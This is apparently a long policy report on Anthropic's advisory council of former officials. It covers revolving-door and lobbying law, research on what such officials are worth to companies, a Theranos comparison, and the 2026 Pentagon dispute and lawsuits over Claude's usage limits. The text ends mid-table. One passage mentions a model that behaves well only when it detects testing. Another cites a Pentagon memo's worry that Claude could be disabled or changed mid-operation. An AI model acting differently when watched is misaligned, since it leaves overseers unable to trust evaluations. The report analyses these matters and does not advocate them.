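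A more detailed version of the case concerns donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) follows Jason Matheny, who was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. Matheny had founded a research centre at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He joined Biden's White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre, using a law that lets agencies borrow academics. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic urged Trump to keep the chip controls.

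Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" through such arrangements. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents don't show that Anthropic or its investors directed anything. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy began funding the centre two years before Anthropic existed. A simpler explanation is that Moskovitz gave money to people who already worried about AI and China, and that some of them went into government while others started or joined a company. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which makes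 its complaint quite close to Davis's. Both are objections to a small group of like-minded people turning up in the think tanks, the government and the company. Critics fault the group for being too fond of the security state, if they are on the left, or of regulation, if they are on the right.

Anthropic's council probably reduced this problem slightly for critics on the right but worsened it for those on the left. It added several Republicans from outside that group of donors and researchers, but they also came from the security establishment.

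### Access as a route for safety arguments

Political access can help safety, because officials can't act on a warning they never hear. Suppose Anthropic's researchers found that a model gave worse answers when a military user put it under time pressure. Tester could explain to the senators who fund the Pentagon why they should pay for more testing, and they might listen to him sooner than to a young researcher. Anthropic's lobbyists already work on related questions. In the second quarter of 2026, they lobbied on two Senate bills about military AI and on the company's dispute over acceptable uses. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action, which totaled $40 million, were also meant to promote safeguards, an unusual purpose for corporate political spending.

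The same meeting can serve both purposes. If a former official asks Congress to limit how the military uses AI, the limit may prevent serious harm. It may also resemble a rule that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't, in which case passing it would remove a disadvantage for Anthropic in bidding for contracts. Officials who hear the request can't easily tell which motive is behind it, and Sacks's accusation shows how readily an unfriendly official will assume it is commercial.

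Council members would be most persuasive on safety if they sometimes asked officials for things that cost Anthropic money. If a former CIA deputy director told a Senate committee that agencies shouldn't yet use any company's model, including Claude, for a certain task, senators would have little reason to think the advice was a sales pitch. No member appears to have done this publicly in the Council's name.

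## What former officials may do for a company, and what must be disclosed

Whether the Council mainly provides expertise or access depends on what its members do for Anthropic. American law forbids some of the work they might do and requires disclosure of other work. But it is much stricter about former officials contacting old colleagues for a company than about their advising the company on whom to contact.

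### Limits on contact

The main law is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Someone who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Most of its rules forbid communicating with officials, or appearing before them, on someone else's behalf and with intent to influence them.

A former executive branch official who personally worked on a company's contract is permanently barred from trying to influence an agency or court about that contract, except on the government's behalf. The bar applies only to matters that involved specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit, so someone who helped write a general policy on AI may still try to influence the government on that policy. A similar two-year bar covers such matters if they were pending under the official's responsibility during her last year of service, even if she never worked on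 them.

The cooling-off periods depend on whom the former official contacts. For a year after leaving, a senior executive branch official may not contact her old department about anything she wants it to act on. For cabinet secretaries and a few others, the ban lasts two years and also covers senior appointees in every other department. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying anyone in either house of Congress.

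Senior congressional staff face lobbying limits for one year after they leave. A former Senate aide may not lobby anyone in the Senate during that time. The rule is much looser for a former aide to the Speaker of the House, such as Josh Hodges, who only has to avoid lobbying the House leadership and its staff. It is unclear when Hodges and Mike Kuiken left their congressional jobs, so their year may not have been over when they joined the Council.

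Part-time advisers face lighter restrictions. Richard Fontaine sat on the Defense Policy Board until 2025. The permanent bar covers that service, but the one-year bar applies only if he worked at least 60 days in his final year.

### Advice behind the scenes

None of these rules stops a former official from advising Anthropic. Section 207 restricts advice in only a few situations, such as a trade negotiation the official has just worked on. It also bars former senators and senior officials from helping a foreign government influence a US official for a year after they leave office. The Council's role includes supporting allied democracies, so its newest members would have needed to be careful if Anthropic and the British government were jointly pressing the US government to share a model.

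Otherwise, a former official can write a company's memo to an agency, predict the agency's objections and prepare the executive who will attend the meeting. Office of Government Ethics regulations treat this help as a forbidden communication if the former official intends the agency to know who it came from. That rule is awkward to apply to a council whose members Anthropic has named publicly. Jill Hruby could have drafted a paper for Anthropic to send to the Department of Energy as long as she didn't intend the department to know it came from her, but anyone there who had read the announcement might have guessed that it did.

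President Biden tried to close part of this gap. His ethics order lengthened the cooling-off period for his appointees and banned them for a year from "shadow lobbying", which means advising people who lobby. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). David Cohen, Christopher Fonzone and Hruby left office at about the same time. The revocation apparently released all three from the ban, which would otherwise have applied to them until about January 2026, including the Council's first months.

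Congress has set stricter rules for former Pentagon officials. Section 1045 of the defence policy law for 2018 bars former senior defence officials from lobbying contacts about the department and from "behind-the-scenes" lobbying activities, according to Inside Political Law (2018), a law firm's blog. The bar also covers lobbying other federal officials on defence matters, according to U.S. Army guidance. It lasts two years for three-star officers and above and for civilians of equal rank, according to Mondaq's *What All Defense Contractors Should Know About New DOD-Specific Lobbying Restrictions*, and one year for the tier below.

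Dave Luber is probably the only Council member this rule affected. He left the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, in May 2025. Assuming the rule hadn't changed, it covered him until May 2026 or May 2027, depending on his grade, which isn't in his biography. During that time he could tell Anthropic how to protect its models from foreign spies, or how a classified network works, but he couldn't help it prepare a pitch to the Pentagon's political leaders. Patrick Shanahan left the department in 2019, so any bar on him ended years ago.

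IDA, a nonprofit research institute that works mainly for the government, thinks section 1045 is badly designed. It found that the ban on behind-the-scenes help does little to stop former officials from using improper influence, and that it covers even trivial amounts of work. It also objected that the rule keeps former officials away from officials outside the Pentagon whom they probably never knew. These complaints are reasonable if improper influence means using old friendships. They are weaker if the worry is that a company can buy an insider's knowledge of how to win a decision, because an insider can sell that knowledge without knowing the officials who make the decision.

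Section 207 also makes an exception for former executive officials who contact their old agency solely to give it scientific or technological information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. Hruby could therefore have explained a flaw in a nuclear safety test to the Department of Energy, but couldn't have asked it to renew a contract. This exception doesn't cover former senators. They can give sworn testimony, and they can make statements based on their own special knowledge if nobody pays them for it, though someone on a company's payroll might find it hard to show that a statement was unpaid.

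### When an adviser has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't forbid anything that section 207 allows. It requires some people who lobby to do so on the record. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who

- is paid by a client,
- makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and
- spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

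Lobbying activities include preparing for contacts as well as making them. A lobbying firm, which can be one self-employed person, needn't register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists needn't register either if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying, but Anthropic spends far more.

The guidance gives an example of two lawyers who work for the same client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and contacts officials. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so their firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays for their lobbying.

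A Council member could easily do the same. Suppose Roy Blunt gave Anthropic ten hours a month, or 30 hours a quarter. He would reach the 20% threshold at six hours of lobbying. If each call to a senator took 15 minutes, plus 15 minutes to prepare, he could make eleven calls a quarter and remain below it. The test measures lobbying as a share of the work for one client, so the more ordinary advice he gave Anthropic, the more senators he could call without registering. If he made two calls and did nothing else for Anthropic, he would exceed the threshold, though the $3,500 exemption might still apply.

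He would have to be careful about which calls counted as lobbying contacts. A routine question about a bill's progress normally doesn't count, but the guidance has an exception for people with the right connections. In its example, a former chief of staff calls her old boss to ask about a bill that affects her client. The presumption is that the client sees the call as part of an effort to influence the boss. A former senator calling a former colleague is in much the same position.

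The Act also doesn't cover most of the people who buy things for the government. In the executive branch, a lobbying contact has to be with a political appointee, a member of the White House staff, or a general or admiral. Anthropic could repeatedly press a career programme manager or a colonel to buy Claude without making a lobbying contact. The Act exempts technical conversations that an existing contract requires, but not attempts to win a new contract from a covered official. These two gaps may explain why the Pentagon isn't among the offices listed in Anthropic's lobbying reports.

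### Tester, Blunt and Hruby on 27 August 2025

The table applies section 207 to three members on the day Anthropic announced the Council.

| Member | Could not approach for Anthropic | Until | Could approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Tester | Anyone in either house of Congress | January 2027 | The whole executive branch, including the Pentagon and White House |
| Roy Blunt | No one off limits | His two years ended in January 2025 | Congress and the executive branch |
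| Jill Hruby | The Department of Energy, on any matter | January 2026 | Congress, the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Jill Hruby | Any agency or court, about testing that Anthropic did with her agency | January 2027, or for life if she worked on it personally | Congress |

Tester's case is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted him for introductions. His most valuable contacts were the senators who write the defence spending bill, and he couldn't lawfully lobby them for Anthropic during the Council's first 16 months. Even asking one of them to meet Anthropic's chief executive would have been risky, because section 207 lacks the lobbying law's exception for administrative matters such as simple meeting requests.

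He was free to do nearly everything else. He could have telephoned the defense secretary, or told Anthropic's lobbyists which senator worried about which programme. He could also tell senators that the Pentagon should pay for more testing of AI models, as long as he was speaking for himself. Coming from a paid adviser to Anthropic, though, this may not sound like only his own view.

Blunt's cooling-off period ended almost eight months before the Council began, so he could lobby any senator for Anthropic, and the only question was whether he had to register. He had joined a lobbying firm in 2023, during that period. The Missouri Times reported that the group he chairs there would give policy advice, assess clients' "government risk" and help them "navigate Washington". A former senator can lawfully do all of that in his first year out of office, provided someone else contacts Congress for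 the clients.

Hruby's position is the most complicated, because her old agency was already working with Anthropic while she ran it. The one-year bar covered the whole Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons agency. The law lets ethics officials narrow the bar by treating part of a department as separate, but not for someone of her rank. The bar didn't cover the staff of the weapons laboratories, who work for contractors, so she could have talked to Lawrence Livermore's managers about how they were using Claude, as long as she wasn't using them to pass a message to the department.

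The rules are harder to apply to the nuclear tests of Claude, which were due to continue after Hruby left and so were pending under her responsibility at the time. If the arrangement with Anthropic counts as a matter between specific parties, as it probably does, she couldn't lobby any agency about it until January 2027. If she took part in it personally, for example by approving it, the ban is permanent. The classifier that Anthropic and the agency began building after she left might count as the same matter or a new one, and a lawyer would want to compare the agreements before deciding which.

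So the Council member who knew most about Anthropic's best-known safety project with the government may have been the least free to discuss it with the government. She could still advise Anthropic on it, as long as she didn't reveal any secrets she had to keep.

Cohen couldn't approach the CIA for Anthropic until January 2026, and the restriction lasted longer for any specific matter he had handled that now involved the company. But from the day he left the agency, he could have lobbied the Senate committee that oversees it.

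### A search of the lobbying registers

No lobbying filing found so far, from Anthropic or an outside firm, lists a Council member as a lobbyist for the company. The Washington Examiner names two of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists, Rachel Appleton and Mary Croghan, both former congressional staff. Blunt's firm isn't among the outside firms found lobbying for Anthropic. The search didn't cover every quarterly report from every firm, so such a filing could still exist.

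If there really is no filing, that rules out only the crudest version of the access theory, in which members regularly lobby for Anthropic and disclose it. There would be no filing for an adviser who never contacts an official, or for one who makes eleven calls a quarter.

### The commission on China

Hodges and Kuiken advised Anthropic while serving on a commission that advises Congress about China. Section 207 mostly deals with people who have left government, so it doesn't settle what a serving commissioner may do for a company. It is not established what the commission's own ethics rules require of them, including whether they must disclose outside clients to the congressional leaders who appointed them, or sit out a vote on a recommendation that would help a client.

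Section 207 may also do little to restrain them after they leave. If the commission counts as an office of the legislative branch, the bar lasts a year and covers only contacts with the commission. It applies only to people who held a highly paid post there for at least 60 days of their final year. A commissioner could presumably lobby the senators who read the commission's report as soon as it was published, unless restrictions from another job in Congress applied.

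### What the public can find out

If a member registered as a lobbyist for Anthropic, public filings would show the member's name, the subjects of the lobbying, which chambers or agencies it reached, and any senior government post the member had held in the previous 20 years. They wouldn't show which officials the member spoke to or what they said to each other. If an official asks, anyone making an oral lobbying contact must name the client and say whether they are registered.

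Very little of the Council's other work would appear in public records. Neither lobbying law requires Anthropic to publish Council members' advice, pay or meeting dates. For two years after leaving office, some former defence officials must get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a defence contractor, and Luber may have needed one. But the department keeps those opinions in a database for its inspector general, not in a public register (Department of Defense, 2014).

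Hruby and Cohen would have filed financial disclosure forms when they left office, listing any job they had already arranged. An agreement with Anthropic would appear there only if they had made it by January 2025, seven months before the announcement.

The best remaining tool is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request emails and calendars from executive agencies. A journalist could ask the Pentagon for its correspondence with each of the eleven members and, after a long wait, might get some of it, heavily redacted. The Act doesn't apply to Congress, where Blunt and Tester have most of their contacts, or to Anthropic.

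## What studies of former officials in business have found

Public records contain very little about what the Council's members do for Anthropic, but economists have studied thousands of other former officials who went to work for companies. They often ask whether companies benefit from these people's knowledge or their contacts. This is hard to answer because former officials usually have both. Someone who spent ten years in a senator's office learned how defence bills are written and also made friends with the people who write them, so the salary an employer pays them covers both.

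### Lobbyists who lose their senator

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of contacts from the value of knowledge by comparing lobbyists' revenue before and after a politician they had once worked for left Congress. When the politician leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but still knows as much about legislation. Former Senate aides lost 24% of their revenue when their senator left.

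In *The Power of K Street*, which describes an earlier version of the work, the same economists estimate the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, lasting at least three years. Ties to senators were worth more than ties to representatives, and ties to senior politicians more than those to junior ones. The lobbyists' revenue fell suddenly when the politician left. If weak aides had simply worked for weak politicians and both were already in decline, it should have fallen gradually.

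The 24% is roughly the value of a single contact, so the other 76% of a lobbyist's value may reflect other contacts as well as knowledge. A former aide also knows other senators, their staff and people in the agencies, and keeps those contacts when one senator retires. *The revolving door* (Draca, 2012) also acknowledges having no direct evidence that clients got anything from Congress for their money.

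In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) directly compared the roles of lobbyists' contacts and expertise, using federal lobbying records for about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, the lobbyists who had donated to him tended to start lobbying on defence too, which someone selling knowledge of health care would have little reason to do.

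But expertise also mattered. About 17% of the nonspecialists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. Politicians seem more willing to deal with people from the other party when they have useful expertise. If the same is true for the council, a Republican senator might listen to Jill Hruby about warheads even though she served under Joe Biden.

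Bertrand and colleagues also found that clients paid 3% to 5% more for lobbying work if the team included a relevant specialist, and 8% to 10% more if it included someone with a relevant connection. The largest premium, about 20%, was for experience in the White House. When they tried to isolate what each lobbyist added, specialists added no more than other lobbyists.

These prices are weaker evidence of usefulness than they look, because they also depend on scarcity. If fifty lobbyists understand crop insurance and three know the committee chair, clients will pay more for the three, even if they need the knowledge of crop insurance more. Some of the knowledge on the Council is also scarce, since only a handful of people have ever run the nuclear weapons agency.

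Former members of Congress are especially valuable to lobbying firms. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* compares people who narrowly won a seat with people who narrowly lost, who should be similar in most other ways, and finds that the former members later brought in more revenue. Former staff out-earned their peers mainly in uncertain times. McCrain, using data from 2001 to 2020, found that a lobbying firm's revenue also rose when one of its lobbyists took a government job, by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year. This gives some support to the idea that Anthropic might benefit if David Cohen, for example, returned to office.

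### Advisers who never register

The closest published parallel to the Council may be *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023), a study of former members of Congress and senior staff who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser, and its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. He didn't register as a lobbyist until 2016.

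One case proves little, since the firm might have been growing anyway, so d'Este and colleagues compared many firms before and after unregistered staff with a background in Congress joined them. Lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20%. They also checked whether any extra employee had this effect, perhaps by freeing the registered lobbyists to see more clients, and found that unregistered staff with no background in Congress did not.

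The gain was about as large as that from a typical registered lobbyist. Either the newcomers stayed below the 20% threshold for registering and were about five times as productive as a typical lobbyist, or many of them were lobbying more than they admitted.

The extra revenue may have a more innocent explanation. In a later version of the paper, d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) found that it came mainly from new clients. A client might well choose a firm because a former senator works there, even if the senator never calls anyone on the client's behalf. In that case the firm is earning money mostly from the senator's reputation, which takes very little of the senator's time. The Council could have helped Anthropic in the same way.

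### Boards and the 1994 election

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared the federal contracts of publicly traded American companies before and after the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994. Companies whose boards had ties to the Republicans gained contracts, and those with ties to the Democrats lost them. The paper describes both changes as large. An earlier version by Rocholl, Goldman and So found a similar pattern around the 2000 election.

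The design resembles the study of departing senators, because an election changes who holds power but not what a director knows about running a programme. One weakness is that a new majority might favour industries that already support it, whoever sits on their boards. But Goldman and colleagues controlled for differences between industries, and the result held.

If this applied to the Council, its even party split should limit both Anthropic's losses and its gains when Congress changes hands.

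The split is only weak evidence that Anthropic was thinking about insurance. If Anthropic had ignored party and each of the ten partisan members had been equally likely to come from either one, it would have ended up with five from each party about a quarter of the time. A company might also want both parties because their officials have run the agencies at different times and learned different things.

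### Hiring from the agencies

Most of the Council's security experts came from executive agencies. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) is the largest study of people with that background. It covers 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018, and identifies those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. More than half the firms had at least one former agency employee in a top position.

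The study compared a firm's contracts with the official's old agency against the same firm's contracts with other agencies in the same year, so that a general rise in the firm's government sales wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the hire. After a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract there in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. A 10% chance, for example, would rise to about 17% to 19%. Firms that hired people who had left earlier saw no such gain.

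Emery and Faccio describe this as support for the "knowledge" hypothesis, but their "knowledge" includes personal connections, so the finding doesn't specifically support the expertise reading of the Council. They use the word to rule out corruption, in which an official does a company favours while in office and then gets a job as a reward. The effect disappears for people who left government long ago, but this doesn't separate expertise from connections either, because contacts lose their value as quickly as information does.

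The timing is a further problem, because firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year *before* the appointment. Emery and Faccio call this evidence limited, and suggest that some firms hire a former official to help carry out a contract they have already won. That seems plausible, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the later business the official brought in. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement likewise came before the Council. If its federal sales had then grown, a researcher would have had trouble telling whether the Council caused the growth or was just a sign that Anthropic expected it.

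The study also gives a reason to worry about former officials' expertise. After hiring them, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. Most of this happened in simple contracts, where complexity doesn't easily explain the changes. A firm that knows an agency's procedures well can bid low, win, and raise the price later. Emery and Faccio's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the extra cost at nearly $30 billion over the period. So even if Anthropic had chosen the Council's members only for their expertise, the government wouldn't necessarily benefit.

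Research from outside the United States suggests more clearly that former officials' value to companies comes from their connections. Incerti's *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) uses about a decade of records on the first job each former Japanese civil servant took after leaving government. Large companies mostly wanted senior people from the powerful economic ministries. Companies that hired them received more government loans in later years, and their share prices rose when they announced the appointments. In interviews, officials and executives valued former bureaucrats for their connections but often thought they lacked technical or managerial skill.

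Japanese officials are usually generalists, however, so this finding fits a foreign policy adviser such as Richard Fontaine better than a cybersecurity specialist such as Dave Luber. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024), which covers many countries, also finds that politically connected firms win more and larger contracts.

### Defence contractors

*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) examined announcements about Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees from six administrations. When a company hired one after he left office, its share price tended to rise more than market movements would predict. Patrick Shanahan, a former deputy secretary of defense, is the only Council member in this category. Such a rise shows that investors expected to gain from the hire, but not whether they valued the appointee's knowledge of procurement or his personal connections.

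For *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data. About 100,000 senior officials and acquisition officials (those who manage and buy weapons and supplies) left the Pentagon from 2014 to 2019. In 2019, 1,718 of them worked for 14 of the largest contractors. Of these, 94% had been acquisition officials, mostly at the level of a captain, a colonel or a mid-ranking civil servant. Only 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians.

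*Brass Parachutes*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, gives a very different impression. It counted 645 cases in 2018 in which the top 20 contractors hired former senior officials, nearly 90% of whom became registered lobbyists. Both counts can be right. POGO searched public sources for senior people, and lobbyists are easy to find there because they have to register. GAO could see everyone on the payroll, including former programme managers who now work on delivery schedules.

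GAO also found that contractors don't keep good track of the former officials they employ. Ten contractors reported employing 816, while GAO's records showed 1,149.

Companies selling ordinary commercial products could evidently do a lot of business with the Pentagon while employing few or no former officials. McKesson, which distributes medicines, had $2.7 billion in Pentagon contracts that year and employed ten or fewer of the people GAO counted, compared with 315 at Raytheon and 253 at Lockheed Martin. Anthropic is somewhere between McKesson and those two companies, because Claude is a commercial product but Claude Gov runs on classified networks and does work unlike a drug distributor's.

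### How much applies to an advisory council

Searches turned up no study that measures what a company gains from an advisory council of former officials. There is older research on the scientific advisory boards of biotechnology companies. In a 1996 study, the economists David Audretsch and Paula Stephan argued that professors on these boards could pass on knowledge, help direct a company's research, and reassure investors that its science was sound. So with scientists, as with former officials, it is hard to tell how much a company gains from their advice and how much from their reputation.

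The table compares the people in the main studies with the Council's members.

| Study | Former officials covered | What it measures | Closest Council members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Congressional aides who became lobbyists | The lobbyist's revenue | Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, if they lobbied |
| d’Este and colleagues | Unregistered former members of Congress and aides at lobbying firms | The firm's lobbying revenue | Roy Blunt and Jon Tester |
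| Goldman and colleagues | Company directors with party ties | The company's federal contracts | Blunt and Tester, but without a director's vote |
| Emery and Faccio | People in top corporate posts, including some advisers | Contracts with the person's old agency | David Cohen, Christopher Fonzone, Hruby and Luber |
| Incerti | Senior Japanese civil servants | Government loans and share prices | Luber, though he is a specialist |

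Most of the former officials in these studies had paid jobs, and many worked full time. Council members probably meet a few times a year, have no vote and may be unpaid, so any effect that depends on hours of work should be smaller. This applies more to advice than to reputation, because lending a name takes no time, while an adviser needs a day or two to find the flaws in a design for a classified network.

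Studies based on the lobbying register also miss most former politicians. Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress* cites research showing that 29% of the 254 senators who left between 1976 and 2012 registered as lobbyists. Many of the others retired, but some, like Daschle, advised clients without registering.

Emery and Faccio use public contract data, which leave out classified contracts, so their results also include little of the intelligence work that Cohen or Luber would know best.

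The largest gap in these studies is that they all measure money. If Luber persuaded Anthropic to spend six months protecting its models from theft, a study of contracts would show no effect, and if Hruby talked the company out of a sale, that would look like a failure. The research is therefore much better at showing whether former officials help a company sell than whether they make it safer.

### Theranos

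Theranos was a California company that claimed it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003. Its directors at various times included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defense secretary William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, and retired Marine general James Mattis. In October 2015, John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines made by other companies. In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

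The directors gave Theranos credibility it hadn't earned. Frist was a surgeon, and another director, William Foege, had led the Centers for Disease Control, but nobody on the board specialised in laboratory testing. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at the company and told him that its quality checks were unsound, but Shultz believed Holmes. By the end of October 2015, Theranos had moved Shultz, Kissinger and several others off the board and onto a "board of counselors", an advisory council of eminent former officials much like Anthropic's.

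The comparison holds in one important way, because the Council's members depend on what Anthropic's staff tell them about technical questions in AI, as Shultz depended on Holmes. An investor or official who took the members' names as proof that Claude is safe would repeat a mistake that Theranos's investors made.

Anthropic differs from Theranos in most other ways. There is no evidence of fraud at Anthropic, and its product plainly works. Theranos kept outsiders away from its device, while anyone can try Claude and compare it with a competitor's model, and government laboratories have tested it. Several council members also know a good deal about the work Anthropic wants them for. Luber can judge whether a system belongs on a classified network, whereas Kissinger, a Theranos director, lacked the expertise to judge a blood test. Theranos's famous names were directors, responsible for supervising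 Holmes, who controlled nearly all the votes. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have that responsibility.

However, use by customers is a much better check on Claude's abilities than on its safety. Customers soon notice if Claude writes bad code, but they can't tell from ordinary use whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being tested. The council's members are not much better placed to judge that than Theranos's directors were to judge its blood tests.

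## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 as a test of the council

Six months to the day after Anthropic announced the Council, Donald Trump and the Pentagon tried to shut the company out of all federal business. The dispute tests whether Anthropic mainly gained political access or expert advice from the Council. If it was access, the advisers should have helped Anthropic avoid this break, or at least made it milder. Expert advice should show in the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon and the terms it refused.

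### Two limits and a deadline

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of the talks, based on emails and sworn statements from both sides. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

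From early December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other about these limits and traded draft contract language. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

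The Pentagon had a reasonable argument too. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and officials didn't want a supplier to add its own limits, which might restrict them in the middle of a war. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a supply chain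 risk is supposedly too dangerous to use, while the Act is for things the country can't do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which, taken literally, would have barred even a caterer at an Army base from using Claude.

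### From the orders to the lawsuits

Many agencies began to comply at once. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI service for agencies, and the Treasury and the State Department dropped it. The nuclear weapons agency that Jill Hruby and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty had both run paused work involving Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Michael finished a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's justification on Monday 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

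Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenges that kind of exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

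On 26 March, the district court temporarily blocked the measures before it, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. In its order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI during a war.

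Other parts of the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were already using it.

In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company took the models offline. They were back by early July. On 2 September, Axios published an interview in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had "done what we asked". A day later, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). The Pentagon was still fighting the company in court at the time.

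### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August 2026, a year after Anthropic announced the Council, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Both courts could be partly right, because they applied different laws to different actions.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and not against arguing openly about a contract. She didn't think an American company could become an adversary by being stubborn.

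The 2018 law instead refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, which is easier to apply to a supplier with no hostile intent. Anthropic objects to this breadth in its later petition to the appeals court. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in the Bot Mutiny blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

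Lin was also reviewing much broader measures. Trump's order applied to agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's announcement extended to companies' private business. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. They had also described the formal designation as much narrower than his announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. That restriction is easier to defend than an order for everyone else to stop using Claude.

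| Government action | What it covered | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | Lin ruled that agencies could not lawfully carry it out |
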